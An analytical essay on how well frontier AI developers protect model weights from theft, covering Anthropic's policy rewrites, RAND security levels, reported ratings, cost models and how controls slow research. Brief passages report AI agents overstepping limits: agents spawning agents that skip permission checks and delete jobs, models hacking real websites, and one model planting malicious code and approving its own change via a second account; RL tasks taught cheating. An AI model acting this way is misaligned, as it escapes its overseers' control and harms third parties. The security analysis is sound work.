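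Habryka has the better reading of the text. Anthropic attached its footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", and separately required itself to document how it would meet the standard in a partner's environment. It is less clear that Anthropic broke the policy. The standard called for high protection against *most* attackers, and the risk of an enormous scandal is a real, though not technical, deterrent to a cloud company stealing from a major customer. Outsiders also could not see what Anthropic had installed on the rented machines.

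The outcome of this argument hardly matters for theft by states. A foreign intelligence service would not need an order from Amazon's management, because it could bribe or hack one well-placed technician at a data centre. Anthropic had already excluded targeted state operations and state-compromised insiders, whoever employed them, from the threats ASL-3 covers. Any serious attempt at SL4 would have to include the cloud companies, and Anthropic cannot rebuild their data centres by itself.

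Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite, said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. He added that the dispute had made him more doubtful about putting so much specific detail in the policy.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by states, now labeled with RAND's term SL4, became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and dropped the pledge to pause.

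Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also cover the insiders excluded in 2025. In the current version, Anthropic recommends that, for models that automate AI research, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It suggests controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO".

GovAI describes the rewrite as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong protection and could lower it if competitors did not keep up. Under the new one, it starts with weaker protection and promises to raise it only if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The two rules give the same result when every company is careful. When no company knows what the others are doing, the old rule would keep the strong requirement in place, while the new one would leave Anthropic at ASL-3.

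Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it reported that this had mostly failed. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Meanwhile, politics in the United States had moved towards competitiveness and away from regulation.

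Finally, Anthropic argued that one company might be unable to reach the higher levels of protection alone, citing RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible. That is a reason not to promise SL5, and it counts against the ambitious sketch of 2023. But it is a poor reason to stop promising SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. Nine months earlier, Anthropic itself had called its planned safeguards achievable. The case for moving SL4 from a promise to a recommendation therefore depends mostly on competition and cost.

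### What has replaced the promise

Later revisions have not restored SL4 to Anthropic's own plans. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this did not commit it to pausing. Version 3.4, from July, was still the latest in mid-November.

Version 3.4 changed the trigger for the strongest recommendations. Anthropic explained that it would not count the threshold for automated research as crossed if overall AI progress stayed steady or slowed, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, and the change makes sense for that purpose. It suits weight security less well, because a model that greatly accelerates research is worth stealing even if other obstacles are slowing the field.

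Anthropic's specific security plans are now in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public, non-binding goals that it grades itself on. The main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements to the protection of the weights and the training process by 1 July 2027. Anthropic has redacted parts of the Roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and doesn't mention states or a RAND level in its public summary of this goal. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it was building more data centres of its own. Owning the buildings would reduce the dependence that Habryka complained about.

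The deadline for Anthropic's main security goal fits poorly with its own forecast. In the same October version, Anthropic thought it plausible that AI systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The list of goals it expected to have mostly achieved by then includes better monitoring of its own staff and AI systems, but not the main security goal, which is due several months later.

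Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and revised targets, records a delay to one of the company's "moonshot" security projects. Anthropic had planned to build a small mock research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks, and to have a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines by 15 May 2026. Ten days before that deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on the main security goal instead. It also said that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

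By October Anthropic was more optimistic. It had begun real work on some of the hardest parts of state-level protection, after it had stopped promising such protection. It reported that it had built prototypes of isolated environments and run work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into such environments "in the near future", and had begun to use other controls from the project. But it had done little on the physical security that was supposed to go with them.

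### Retreat or candour

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy contained almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, then decides for itself what counts as one. His conclusion goes a little too far, since Anthropic still commits to ASL-3 and to delays under certain conditions, but it is close to correct for the part of the policy that covers theft by states.

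Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI also reacted badly at first but came to view the change more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They argued that if Anthropic had kept the pledge, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its own models added. The old policy already gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards. Williams and Freund preferred an open change, with regular public risk reports, to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

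They still worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without becoming more open in return. This is a serious concern for the spread of weight security because many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

The rewrite was a retreat, but Anthropic was candid about the pause and did not take the easier course of defining ASL-4 loosely enough to comply. It could have been just as candid while keeping SL4 in its own plans, as a goal with a date and a minimum budget but no pause attached. GovAI suggested something similar when it proposed minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals.

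The retreat removed a future requirement that Anthropic had never worked out in detail, and left existing protections in place. The loss could still be significant, because Anthropic credits the old policy with forcing it to build stronger safeguards by requiring them before it could release a model. Whether SL4 ever becomes a condition of release now depends on Anthropic's competitors.

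## How well the weights are protected in practice

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3, a security level meant to stop criminals but not states.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their systems, was slightly harsher. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what a company needs against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks and what they spend on security. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise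 Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes her as saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews and said RAND had conducted them without access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Anthropic's objection is a good reason to treat the ratings as approximate, but not to assume they are too low. An outside reviewer can miss controls that a company keeps secret, but can just as easily miss that a control described in a policy doesn't work. According to Faisal, Anthropic did not propose a different level.

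Rosen may have relied on the same reviews, so her agreement may not be independent confirmation. The many other news reports that week add no confirmation because they repeat the *Financial Times*, sometimes loosely. The summary at the top of Mehta's article describes both companies as "below" level 3, while the body describes them as "at or below" it. Without the reviews, readers cannot tell whether "just below" means one missing measure or many.

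EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the security level describes each company rather than its models. A single rating can hide large differences in how a company protects different copies of its weights.

### What Anthropic says about its own security

Anthropic's two risk reports from 2026 broadly support the rating. In February, Anthropic listed three kinds of thieves that its ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop. The first is state programmes that specifically target the company, through new methods of attack or by recruiting an employee. The second is about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can exploit zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. The third is insiders with access to the systems that process the weights, whom Anthropic had already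 excluded in May 2025. Anthropic wrote that stopping states and such insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

RAND never expected SL3 to stop states or state-backed groups, so leaving them out is consistent with that level. But RAND designed SL3 partly to deal with employees, so leaving out well-placed insiders falls short of it. Anthropic sorts the possible attacks into six main categories, such as compromised laptops, attacks through suppliers and attacks on cloud systems. None of the six is specifically about bribing or extorting staff, although RAND counted five ways of reaching the weights through people. If Anthropic's protections match its stated scope, the description "just below SL3" is about right.

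However, the ratings may agree with Anthropic's own account partly because they are based on it. If RAND had no access to Anthropic's systems, it may have relied on what Anthropic publishes, including the February report.

The February report also gives an example of how protection can vary within one company. Anthropic offers Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance. At the time, Anthropic had built the most capable version of Claude Gov on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it also served the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 through the commercial clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A spy who wanted that model's abilities could target the commercial clouds instead of the classified network.

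By August 2026 Anthropic had much more capable models, but its stated security scope still excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity blog. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could meet a standard that covered these attackers. The company listed the same ten controls as in February, including two-party approval and egress limits. It may have strengthened them since, but the public cannot tell because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which.

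### How far to trust a company's own account

A company has commercial reasons to exaggerate its security, so Anthropic's admission that it cannot stop state attackers is fairly credible. Its claim that no other developer can stop them either is weaker evidence, because Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' systems and looks better if its own shortfall is normal for the industry. That claim is an informed guess, though probably a correct one given how long RAND expected the strongest measures to take.

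Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was initially sceptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it did not have to. He added that this depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst of it.

Anthropic could also be honest but mistaken. The August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological misuse were off for all the outside contractors who rate its models' answers, roughly 50,000 people. The same setting also turned off the logging of anything the filters would have caught, so Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. The failure did not involve theft, but it shows that a control on a company's list can be off without the company knowing.

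In another incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use, and the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic found out only because one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

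Mowshowitz cites a failure that is closer to weight theft, because it involved an open route out of the network, which a thief would need. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past evaluations.

These failures suggest that the ten controls describe what Anthropic intends more reliably than what it achieves. The best check would be for outsiders to attack the controls and publish what they find. Anthropic has allowed something similar for the system that monitors its AI agents. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking that system in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that friendly hackers also got into Anthropic's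 internal chat on Slack in October, through flaws in other companies' software. That is a bad sign for secrets that employees discuss in writing, but weak evidence about the weights, which should be much harder to reach.

### Why the same controls may protect less over time

In August, Anthropic gave three reasons why protecting its weights is getting harder. The company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI models are also improving faster than defences, so attackers become more capable. Finally, Anthropic is making it harder for customers to misuse or copy its models, for instance by checking customers more strictly and making outputs less useful for distillation, and this makes stealing the weights more attractive.

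There is already some evidence for the second reason. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one challenge 122 times across several models. It had removed Anthropic's normal safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, the model tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project by hiding it inside a genuine bug fix. It picked the wrong project, but it used a second account to approve its own change. Two-party approval therefore protects weights only if a different person controls each account.

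If AI lets a small criminal group carry out attacks that once required a state agency, a developer could keep all its controls and still fall from SL3 to SL2. A rating from 2026 may therefore be too high by 2027 unless the developer keeps improving its security.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

The *Financial Times* ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Most other estimates describe frontier developers as a group. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges their security "broadly equivalent" to SL3, which agrees with the December ratings.

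Older judgements were less favourable. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that some top American AI laboratories had "pitiful" protection against espionage, citing researchers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies. The researchers had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. The accusation applied only to "some" laboratories, so it does not establish that Google DeepMind was one of them. A former member of Anthropic's security team made a similar argument in a talk titled *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights*, but thought the problem was solvable.

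In 2024, RAND found gaps even in the measures it considered most urgent. Reaching roughly SL3 by late 2026 would therefore be real progress, at about the pace RAND thought feasible or somewhat slower. This comparison is rough because the people making these judgements used different standards and had different information.

A separate rating for Google DeepMind would be guesswork on this evidence. Its parent company has long run its own data centres, which might put it ahead of its rivals, but that experience is only indirect evidence of good security. For xAI, the closest thing to an assessment is Stein-Perlman's doubt that the company could stop even a motivated non-state thief. The December ratings also leave out Meta and the Chinese developers, and Anthropic's remark about the whole industry is too general to show how well they protect their weights.

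### How far practice falls short of what the developers recommend

Anthropic recommends about SL4 for models that automate AI research or replace scarce weapons experts. Its own security seems to be at or just below SL3, so it falls short by one level or slightly more. SL4 is now only Anthropic's recommendation to the industry, so the company is not breaking a promise.

A gap of one level is large, because SL4 assumes an attacker with ten times the budget that SL3 does. If Stein-Perlman is right that models which greatly speed up AI research need SL5, the gap is at least two levels, and the attacker's budget is a thousand times what SL3 assumes.

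Google DeepMind recommends SL4 only for models that could fully automate one of its AI teams. If its security is similar to OpenAI's and Anthropic's, it already meets or nearly meets its recommendations for every other kind of model. That assumption is very uncertain, since the company has not published a rating of itself in its framework.

OpenAI's security may be better than its written policy requires. Stein-Perlman estimated in 2025 that the controls OpenAI required for models with "High" capability amounted to SL2 or slightly more, and the December rating is closer to SL3. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has "Critical" hacking capability, and the 2025 framework doesn't specify any attacker that security for such a model must stop. Outsiders therefore can't measure OpenAI's security for this model against its own standard.

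Whether GPT-6 Astra's weights are protected well enough depends on the standard. Google DeepMind recommends only level 2+ for a model that greatly helps with hacking, and OpenAI's reported security would probably meet that. Rosen's standard is whether a company could stop a highly capable state such as China from stealing them, and OpenAI is at least one level short of that.

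## What protection against states costs to build

A developer moving from SL3 to SL4 or SL5 must pay for secure buildings, specialised chips, vetted staff, checks on suppliers and regular testing by skilled attackers. It can buy some of these when it needs them but must plan others years ahead, so the cost depends heavily on when it starts.

The most detailed public plan is the SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues drafted in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project involving AI developers, data-centre companies and government specialists. The first version has 43 controls in ten families, such as physical protection, personnel and supply chains. It deliberately covers only measures with long lead times, and it contains no prices. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, so both companies presumably know what this protection would involve.

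### What a developer can add later

| Part | Examples | Can a developer add it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Sealed, windowless rooms with shielding against radio leaks | With difficulty |
| Chips | Memory that the surrounding computer cannot read; resistance to tampering | Mostly by replacing the chips |
| Staff | Background checks, monitoring, two cleared people always present | Yes, but private vetting may not be good enough |
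| Suppliers | Inspection of parts, lists of approved manufacturers | For new deliveries, but hardly for equipment already in use |
| Testing | Regular attempts to break in and take data out | Yes, but the flaws may be in the buildings or chips |

The building requirements come from the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier without windows. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a state's spies could use to extract information. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include this shielding in the original design as far as practicable. Adding it to a finished data centre would mean resealing every point where a cable, pipe or air duct enters. The standard also calls for shielded cabinets around the machines that hold the weights. These cabinets weaken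 radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. A developer could probably add them to an existing hall more easily than it could rebuild the walls.

Chips are probably the hardest part to speed up. In an ordinary AI server, a general-purpose processor controls the AI chips and can read their memory, so a thief who takes over that processor can copy the weights. The standard calls for AI chips that lock this processor out, encrypt the data they send to one another and resist physical tampering. These features take years to develop, and a chipmaker has to include them before it finalises a design. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the general-purpose processor, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks. A developer could instead let its chips run only programs that it has checked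 for leaks, which would not require the chipmaker's help but might make the system more complicated. The chip problem begins at SL4, where RAND calls for confidential computing.

The standard divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people cleared to the top level may enter the secure area without an escort, and the company rechecks them every 13 months. A company could start this vetting at any time, but it could not easily rely on government clearances instead. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) called the US clearance process too slow for the AI industry and noted that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens.

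Supplier checks extend to the suppliers' own suppliers and include x-raying important parts. A developer can start these checks with its next delivery, but an attacker who altered a chip at the factory could bypass every later defence. Thiergart thinks there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so other controls would have to compensate.

Testing is the easiest part to add late. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that US intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. Commercial testers cannot reproduce some of these methods. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked specifications for top-tier testing as their second most cost-effective priority. However, three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests.

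Thiergart and RAND both expect SL5 to require government help. Thiergart does not expect this of SL4, which depends much more on what the developer decides to pay for, although it still needs suitable chips.

### Why fast construction makes late changes dearer

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nobody can design a chip or build a shielded data centre in six months, so a developer would have to do that work first and leave only the operating restrictions for later. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, thinks that unless developers change course, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research. If AI reaches that point in early 2027, as Anthropic considers plausible, the task force's target will be a year or two late.

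Meanwhile, companies are building data centres very quickly. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists pledges from early 2025 of $500 billion for Stargate, an American data-centre project, and $60–65 billion from Meta. Every hall built without shielding, and every large order of chips without the right security features, adds to what a developer would later have to rebuild, replace or stop using for its most sensitive models.

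Protection against states costs more to build when a developer uses several providers. A developer can write security software once and install it in many places, but each site needs its own changes to walls, wiring and guards. The developer may not own the building, and the landlord may have other customers who do not want the disruption. Each provider also has its own staff and suppliers to vet.

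The work would also take computing power out of use. Suppose a data centre's chips cost $5 billion and stay useful for five years. They lose about $1 billion in value each year, whether or not they are running. If builders have to close the site for six months, the developer or its landlord loses about $500 million before paying for any shielding. Including the shielding in the original design avoids that loss.

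Some early choices are also hard to reverse because training methods depend on them. Under the SL5 standard, the machines that hold the weights form an isolated network inside a single building. People have to carry any data too large for the outgoing connection from site to site on encrypted disks. A developer that trains one model across several distant data centres might have to change its training method substantially, or might find that the method no longer works at all.

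A developer would not need to rebuild everything, though. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind models that do the company's own AI research, not those that serve the public. Nevo suggests starting with small pilot facilities that can run finished models but not train them. These could also house a model whose danger became clear only after training. Such facilities would cost far less than securing all of a developer's data centres, but they would not protect the weights during training.

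### The published figures

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". He proposes that the US government own them and that companies help to run them. The figure seems to cover entire data centres, including computers and power that a developer would need anyway, and he does not give a separate cost for security. It is therefore a rough upper limit on the added cost of SL5, and it does not include the cost of SL4.

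Dollar figures for what developers spend now are harder to find. Faisal reports Anne Neuberger's criticism of security spending at OpenAI and Anthropic but gives no amount for either company. Anthropic's estimate that ASL-3 security would need 5–10% of its employees allows a rough calculation. For every thousand employees, that is 50 to 100 people, and if each cost $500,000 a year (an illustrative figure), the total would be $25–50 million a year. This is much less than Nevo's estimate, but it doesn't include equipment or buildings.

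### How much a company can justify

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published what is now a standard model for deciding how much to spend on security. A company starts with its expected loss, the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. Each extra dollar of security lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before. The company should keep spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb examined two broad families of curves for how spending reduces risk. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%.

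One of these curves shows where the number comes from. Suppose spending z reduces an expected loss E to E × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The company's total cost, z + E × e^(−kz), is lowest when z = ln(kE)/k. This spending is ln(kE)/(kE) of the expected loss, a share that peaks at 1/e when kE equals e. The share is smaller when security is more effective than this, because the company needs less of it, and when security is less effective, because the company gets less for its money. When kE is 1 or lower, the company should spend nothing extra.

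Suppose a theft of weights would cost a developer $20 billion and has a 10% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, so the developer should spend at most about $740 million a year on extra security. On the curve above, spending that much would still leave a 3.7% yearly chance of theft, and reducing it further would cost the company more than it saved.

Suppose this developer is considering a $20 billion SL5 facility that would last ten years. The facility would cost $2 billion a year, far above the ceiling. But if only a third of the price were for security, the relevant cost would be about $670 million a year, just below the ceiling. Whether the investment makes sense for the company could therefore depend on security's share of the price, which Nevo's estimate does not give separately.

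The best amount to spend rises when the calculation includes harm to the public. Suppose the theft would also cost other people $180 billion, for instance through cyberattacks with the stolen model. The expected loss rises to $20 billion a year and the ceiling to about $7.4 billion. If security is as effective as before, the best amount for society as a whole is about $2.4 billion a year, which would reduce the yearly chance of theft to under 0.4%. That is $1.7 billion more than the company's own best choice, and it would prevent another $6.6 billion in expected losses. Only about $660 million of that saving would go to the developer, so a company that considered only its own finances would not spend the extra $1.7 billion.

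This gap is a good reason for public funding, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in measures that companies "cannot justify commercially". The think tank IFP (2025) also proposed that the US government help data-centre builders directly with security design and staff screening.

### Where the model fits badly

The 37% rule assumes that risk falls smoothly as spending rises. Partial protection against states may achieve little, because an attacker who finds one route blocked can try another. Suppose $1.4 billion a year would barely slow a state down but $1.5 billion would stop it almost completely. A developer with an expected loss of $2 billion should then spend the $1.5 billion, or 75% of its expected loss. In 2006 the researcher Jan Willemson showed that some curves within Gordon and Loeb's assumptions justify spending up to half the expected loss, and that slightly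 looser assumptions justify spending almost all of it. So 37% is a useful benchmark for ordinary security spending but not a firm limit for SL4.

The probability of theft is also mostly guesswork, because there are no confirmed cases to estimate it from. If the yearly chance in the example were 1% instead of 10%, the ceiling would fall to $74 million. Two executives who assume different chances could therefore use the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions about SL4. Because states choose their targets, the chance also rises as a model becomes more valuable, and it may depend on how well rival developers protect their models.

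A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, however much damage a stolen model does to everyone else. As models become more dangerous, the public's expected loss could keep growing long after the company's has stopped.

Timing may be the most serious problem. In the Gordon-Loeb model, money buys protection immediately, but a secure building ordered in 2026 would protect the models a developer has in 2028 or 2029. If the developer bases its decision on the value of its current models, and its models keep improving, it will probably spend too little. If it delays the order until the expected loss is large enough to justify the building, it may then have to wait years for it.

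### Whether money explains the delay

One objection is that these sums are small compared with what the industry spends on computing power. A $30 billion facility would cost 6% of what Stargate's backers pledged. A pledge is not the same as spending, but companies that can raise this much capital could probably afford SL4 and perhaps a few SL5 sites.

The objection is right about what developers can afford, but the Gordon-Loeb calculation is about whether the investment would pay off for them. A company that will spend $50 billion on data centres because it expects to earn more than that may still refuse to spend $2 billion on security if most of the benefit goes to other people.

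Cost only partly explains why strong protection has spread slowly. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that security is a burden mainly because it slows down research and products, and much less because of the staff and equipment it requires. He thinks governments and companies could reduce this burden for everyone by sharing research and publishing secure designs. He does not estimate by how much, and he acknowledges that nobody will know how far it can fall until someone tries.

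Anthropic delayed its mock research environment because it needed the same staff for other security work, which also suggests that cash was not the only constraint. More money could have helped it hire people, but not immediately. A developer also cannot pay to skip the years that chipmakers need to design new security features, and it cannot buy the government's legal powers to investigate the developer's employees.

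## What restricted access to weights does to research speed

Researchers can do most testing and generate training data without access to a model's weights, by sending it questions through an internal interface much as a customer would. Other work requires the weights. Fine-tuning changes them. Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, involves reading the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and often altering them to see what happens. When a training run goes wrong, an engineer may have to load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the half-trained model) and search for the layer where the problem began.

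Direct access also lets researchers work quickly. Much AI research consists of changing a few lines of code, running it, checking the result and repeating. Suppose a researcher tries 20 small changes in an eight-hour day, at 15 minutes each. If each change first had to wait two hours for approval, the researcher could finish only three or four. Running several at once would help, but then the researcher could not use one result to design the next test. How much a security control slows research therefore depends mostly on how often it interrupts this cycle.

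### What each of Anthropic's controls costs a researcher

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the ten controls the company considers most notable for protecting its weights. It does not give the working time each control takes, so the burdens in this table are inferences from how the controls work.

| Control | What a researcher has to do | Likely burden |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval | Get a second employee to approve access to weights | Low if rare, high if frequent |
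| Egress limit | Keep large files inside the protected network | Low for most work, high for moving checkpoints |
| Allowlisted software | Run only approved programs on a work laptop | Moderate for people who often try new tools |
| Approved devices | Use a laptop that Anthropic manages | Low |
| Hourly re-authentication | Sign in again each hour when using a privileged cloud account | Low |
| Network segmentation | Work across barriers between more and less sensitive systems | Moderate, depending on where the barriers are |
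| Hardware security keys | Use a physical key to sign in | Very low |
| Cloud storage limits | Save weights only in approved places | Low |
| Central monitoring | Nothing | Very low |
| Network source rules | Carry out sensitive operations only from approved networks | Low, except when travelling |

Hourly re-authentication takes less than three minutes a day, assuming eight sign-ins of 20 seconds each. It applies only to privileged cloud accounts, which many researchers may never use.

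Two-party approval can cost much more. In the process Anthropic described in 2025, an employee who needs the weights signs in with a physical key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to agree. The permission expires after a limited time. This hardly slows someone who needs the weights once a week, but it could cause a serious delay when a training run fails at three in the morning. If the run uses chips that lose $1 billion in value each year, every hour spent looking for a second person wastes about $114,000. A company can avoid most of this cost by always having an approver on duty.

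Frequent requests also make approval less useful. Anthropic noticed this with its coding tool, Claude Code, which often has employees check a command before it runs. Almost none of the commands were malicious, so employees became less careful. People who approve access to weights could become less careful for the same reason. Two-party approval probably protects weights best when requests are rare, which is also when it slows research least.

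The burden of allowlisting depends on where a developer applies it. Anthropic's version covers employees' devices, so it may delay someone who wants a new program on a laptop, but it need not affect experimental code sent to a computing cluster. The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies the same idea to the machines that hold the weights. All code must be tested and digitally signed before it runs on them. The standard also forbids interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command and sees the result at once, and this would interrupt the research cycle at every step.

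How much segmentation slows research also depends on what it separates. Researchers lose no time to a barrier between the payroll system and the training cluster, but a team trying to explain a model's odd behaviour could lose days if a barrier separates it from the training data.

### Why egress limits are easier to accept than isolated networks

With an egress limit of one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes of weights takes about 23 days. The limit barely affects people who only use the model, because a token of text takes up about four bytes and the connection can carry roughly 250,000 tokens a second. A thousand employees using the model at once could each receive 250 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can read.

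A thief would have to use the whole connection for those 23 days, and the employees would notice. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid attention would need about 230 days. One who controlled a machine inside the network could first compress the weights, for instance by storing each number with a quarter as many bits. That would make the model somewhat worse but reduce the 23 days to about six, so a developer should account for compression when setting the limit.

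This limit would affect interpretability researchers more than most. If a model has 100 layers and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, recording them all takes two megabytes per token. A thousand texts of a thousand tokens each would produce two terabytes, which would take as long to copy out of the network as the weights. The researchers would have to analyse the data inside the network and take out only the results. This is feasible, and Thiergart and colleagues recommend it, but the developer has to provide enough computing power and good tools there.

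A developer can also introduce an egress limit gradually. Anthropic called its first version "preliminary" and planned to tighten it over time. It considered the limit more experimental than its other controls, most of which it had copied from security-conscious organisations. But the work helped immediately, because Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which made intruders easier to detect. In the terms of Rogers's theory of diffusion, an egress limit is easy to try and fits reasonably well with how researchers already work.

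An isolated network is much harder to try out. Under the SL5 standard, it has no outside connection. Every machine connects by cable, and staff cannot have wireless devices, cameras or microphones in the secure area, or make video calls there. Data from outside, including code, stays in a separate staging area until it has passed screening for hidden attacks, so a researcher cannot simply download a new software library.

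The standard still allows quick work. Thiergart and colleagues apply the strictest rules only to "weight enclaves", the parts of the isolated network that hold the most dangerous models. Elsewhere in the network, researchers can run code that has not passed full human review, and they can use less dangerous models directly. They could develop a method on a smaller model and take it into the enclave once it works. The rules would most slow people whose problems appear only in the largest model, such as an engineer whose training run fails at full scale.

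Strict compartments, which limit what employees know about one another's work, mainly protect algorithmic secrets. In their scale for protecting such secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce formal compartments at the third level. At the fifth level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They call this particularly challenging for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. They also expect that, at the upper levels, protecting secrets will conflict with productivity more than protecting weights will. A developer that wants to protect only its weights can let its researchers keep discussing their work with each other.

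Developers' disclosures fit this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic now require more than one person to approve access to at least some weights, and they block outgoing connections by default on some of their systems. Neither has said that it uses isolation throughout the company.

### Anthropic's hardening effort of spring 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic began the largest known diversion of staff to security at a frontier developer. Its security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives three reasons. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that the usual access rules and monitoring were not suited to. The company was adding infrastructure so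 quickly that a security team of fixed size could not keep up.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning, the two main stages of training, to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

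Anthropic reports several changes that bear directly on weight theft. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. It also retired some old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolated environments in which its programs run, and expanded monitoring of individual machines.

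If 150 engineers worked on this for three months, at an illustrative $500,000 a year each, their time cost about $19 million, which is small for a frontier developer. The delay to new features may have cost more, but Anthropic has not given a figure for it or said how many researchers took part or how far their own projects fell behind.

Only part of this work was for weight security, so it is not a clean measure of how much weight security slows research. Some of the 150 engineers worked on reliability and privacy, which Anthropic would have had to improve even if nobody wanted to steal its models. Much of the security work was also meant to contain the company's own AI agents. In the same month, Anthropic began a roughly month-long freeze on changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. That delay should not be attributed to security, because Anthropic froze the tasks when flawed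 ones were teaching models to cheat.

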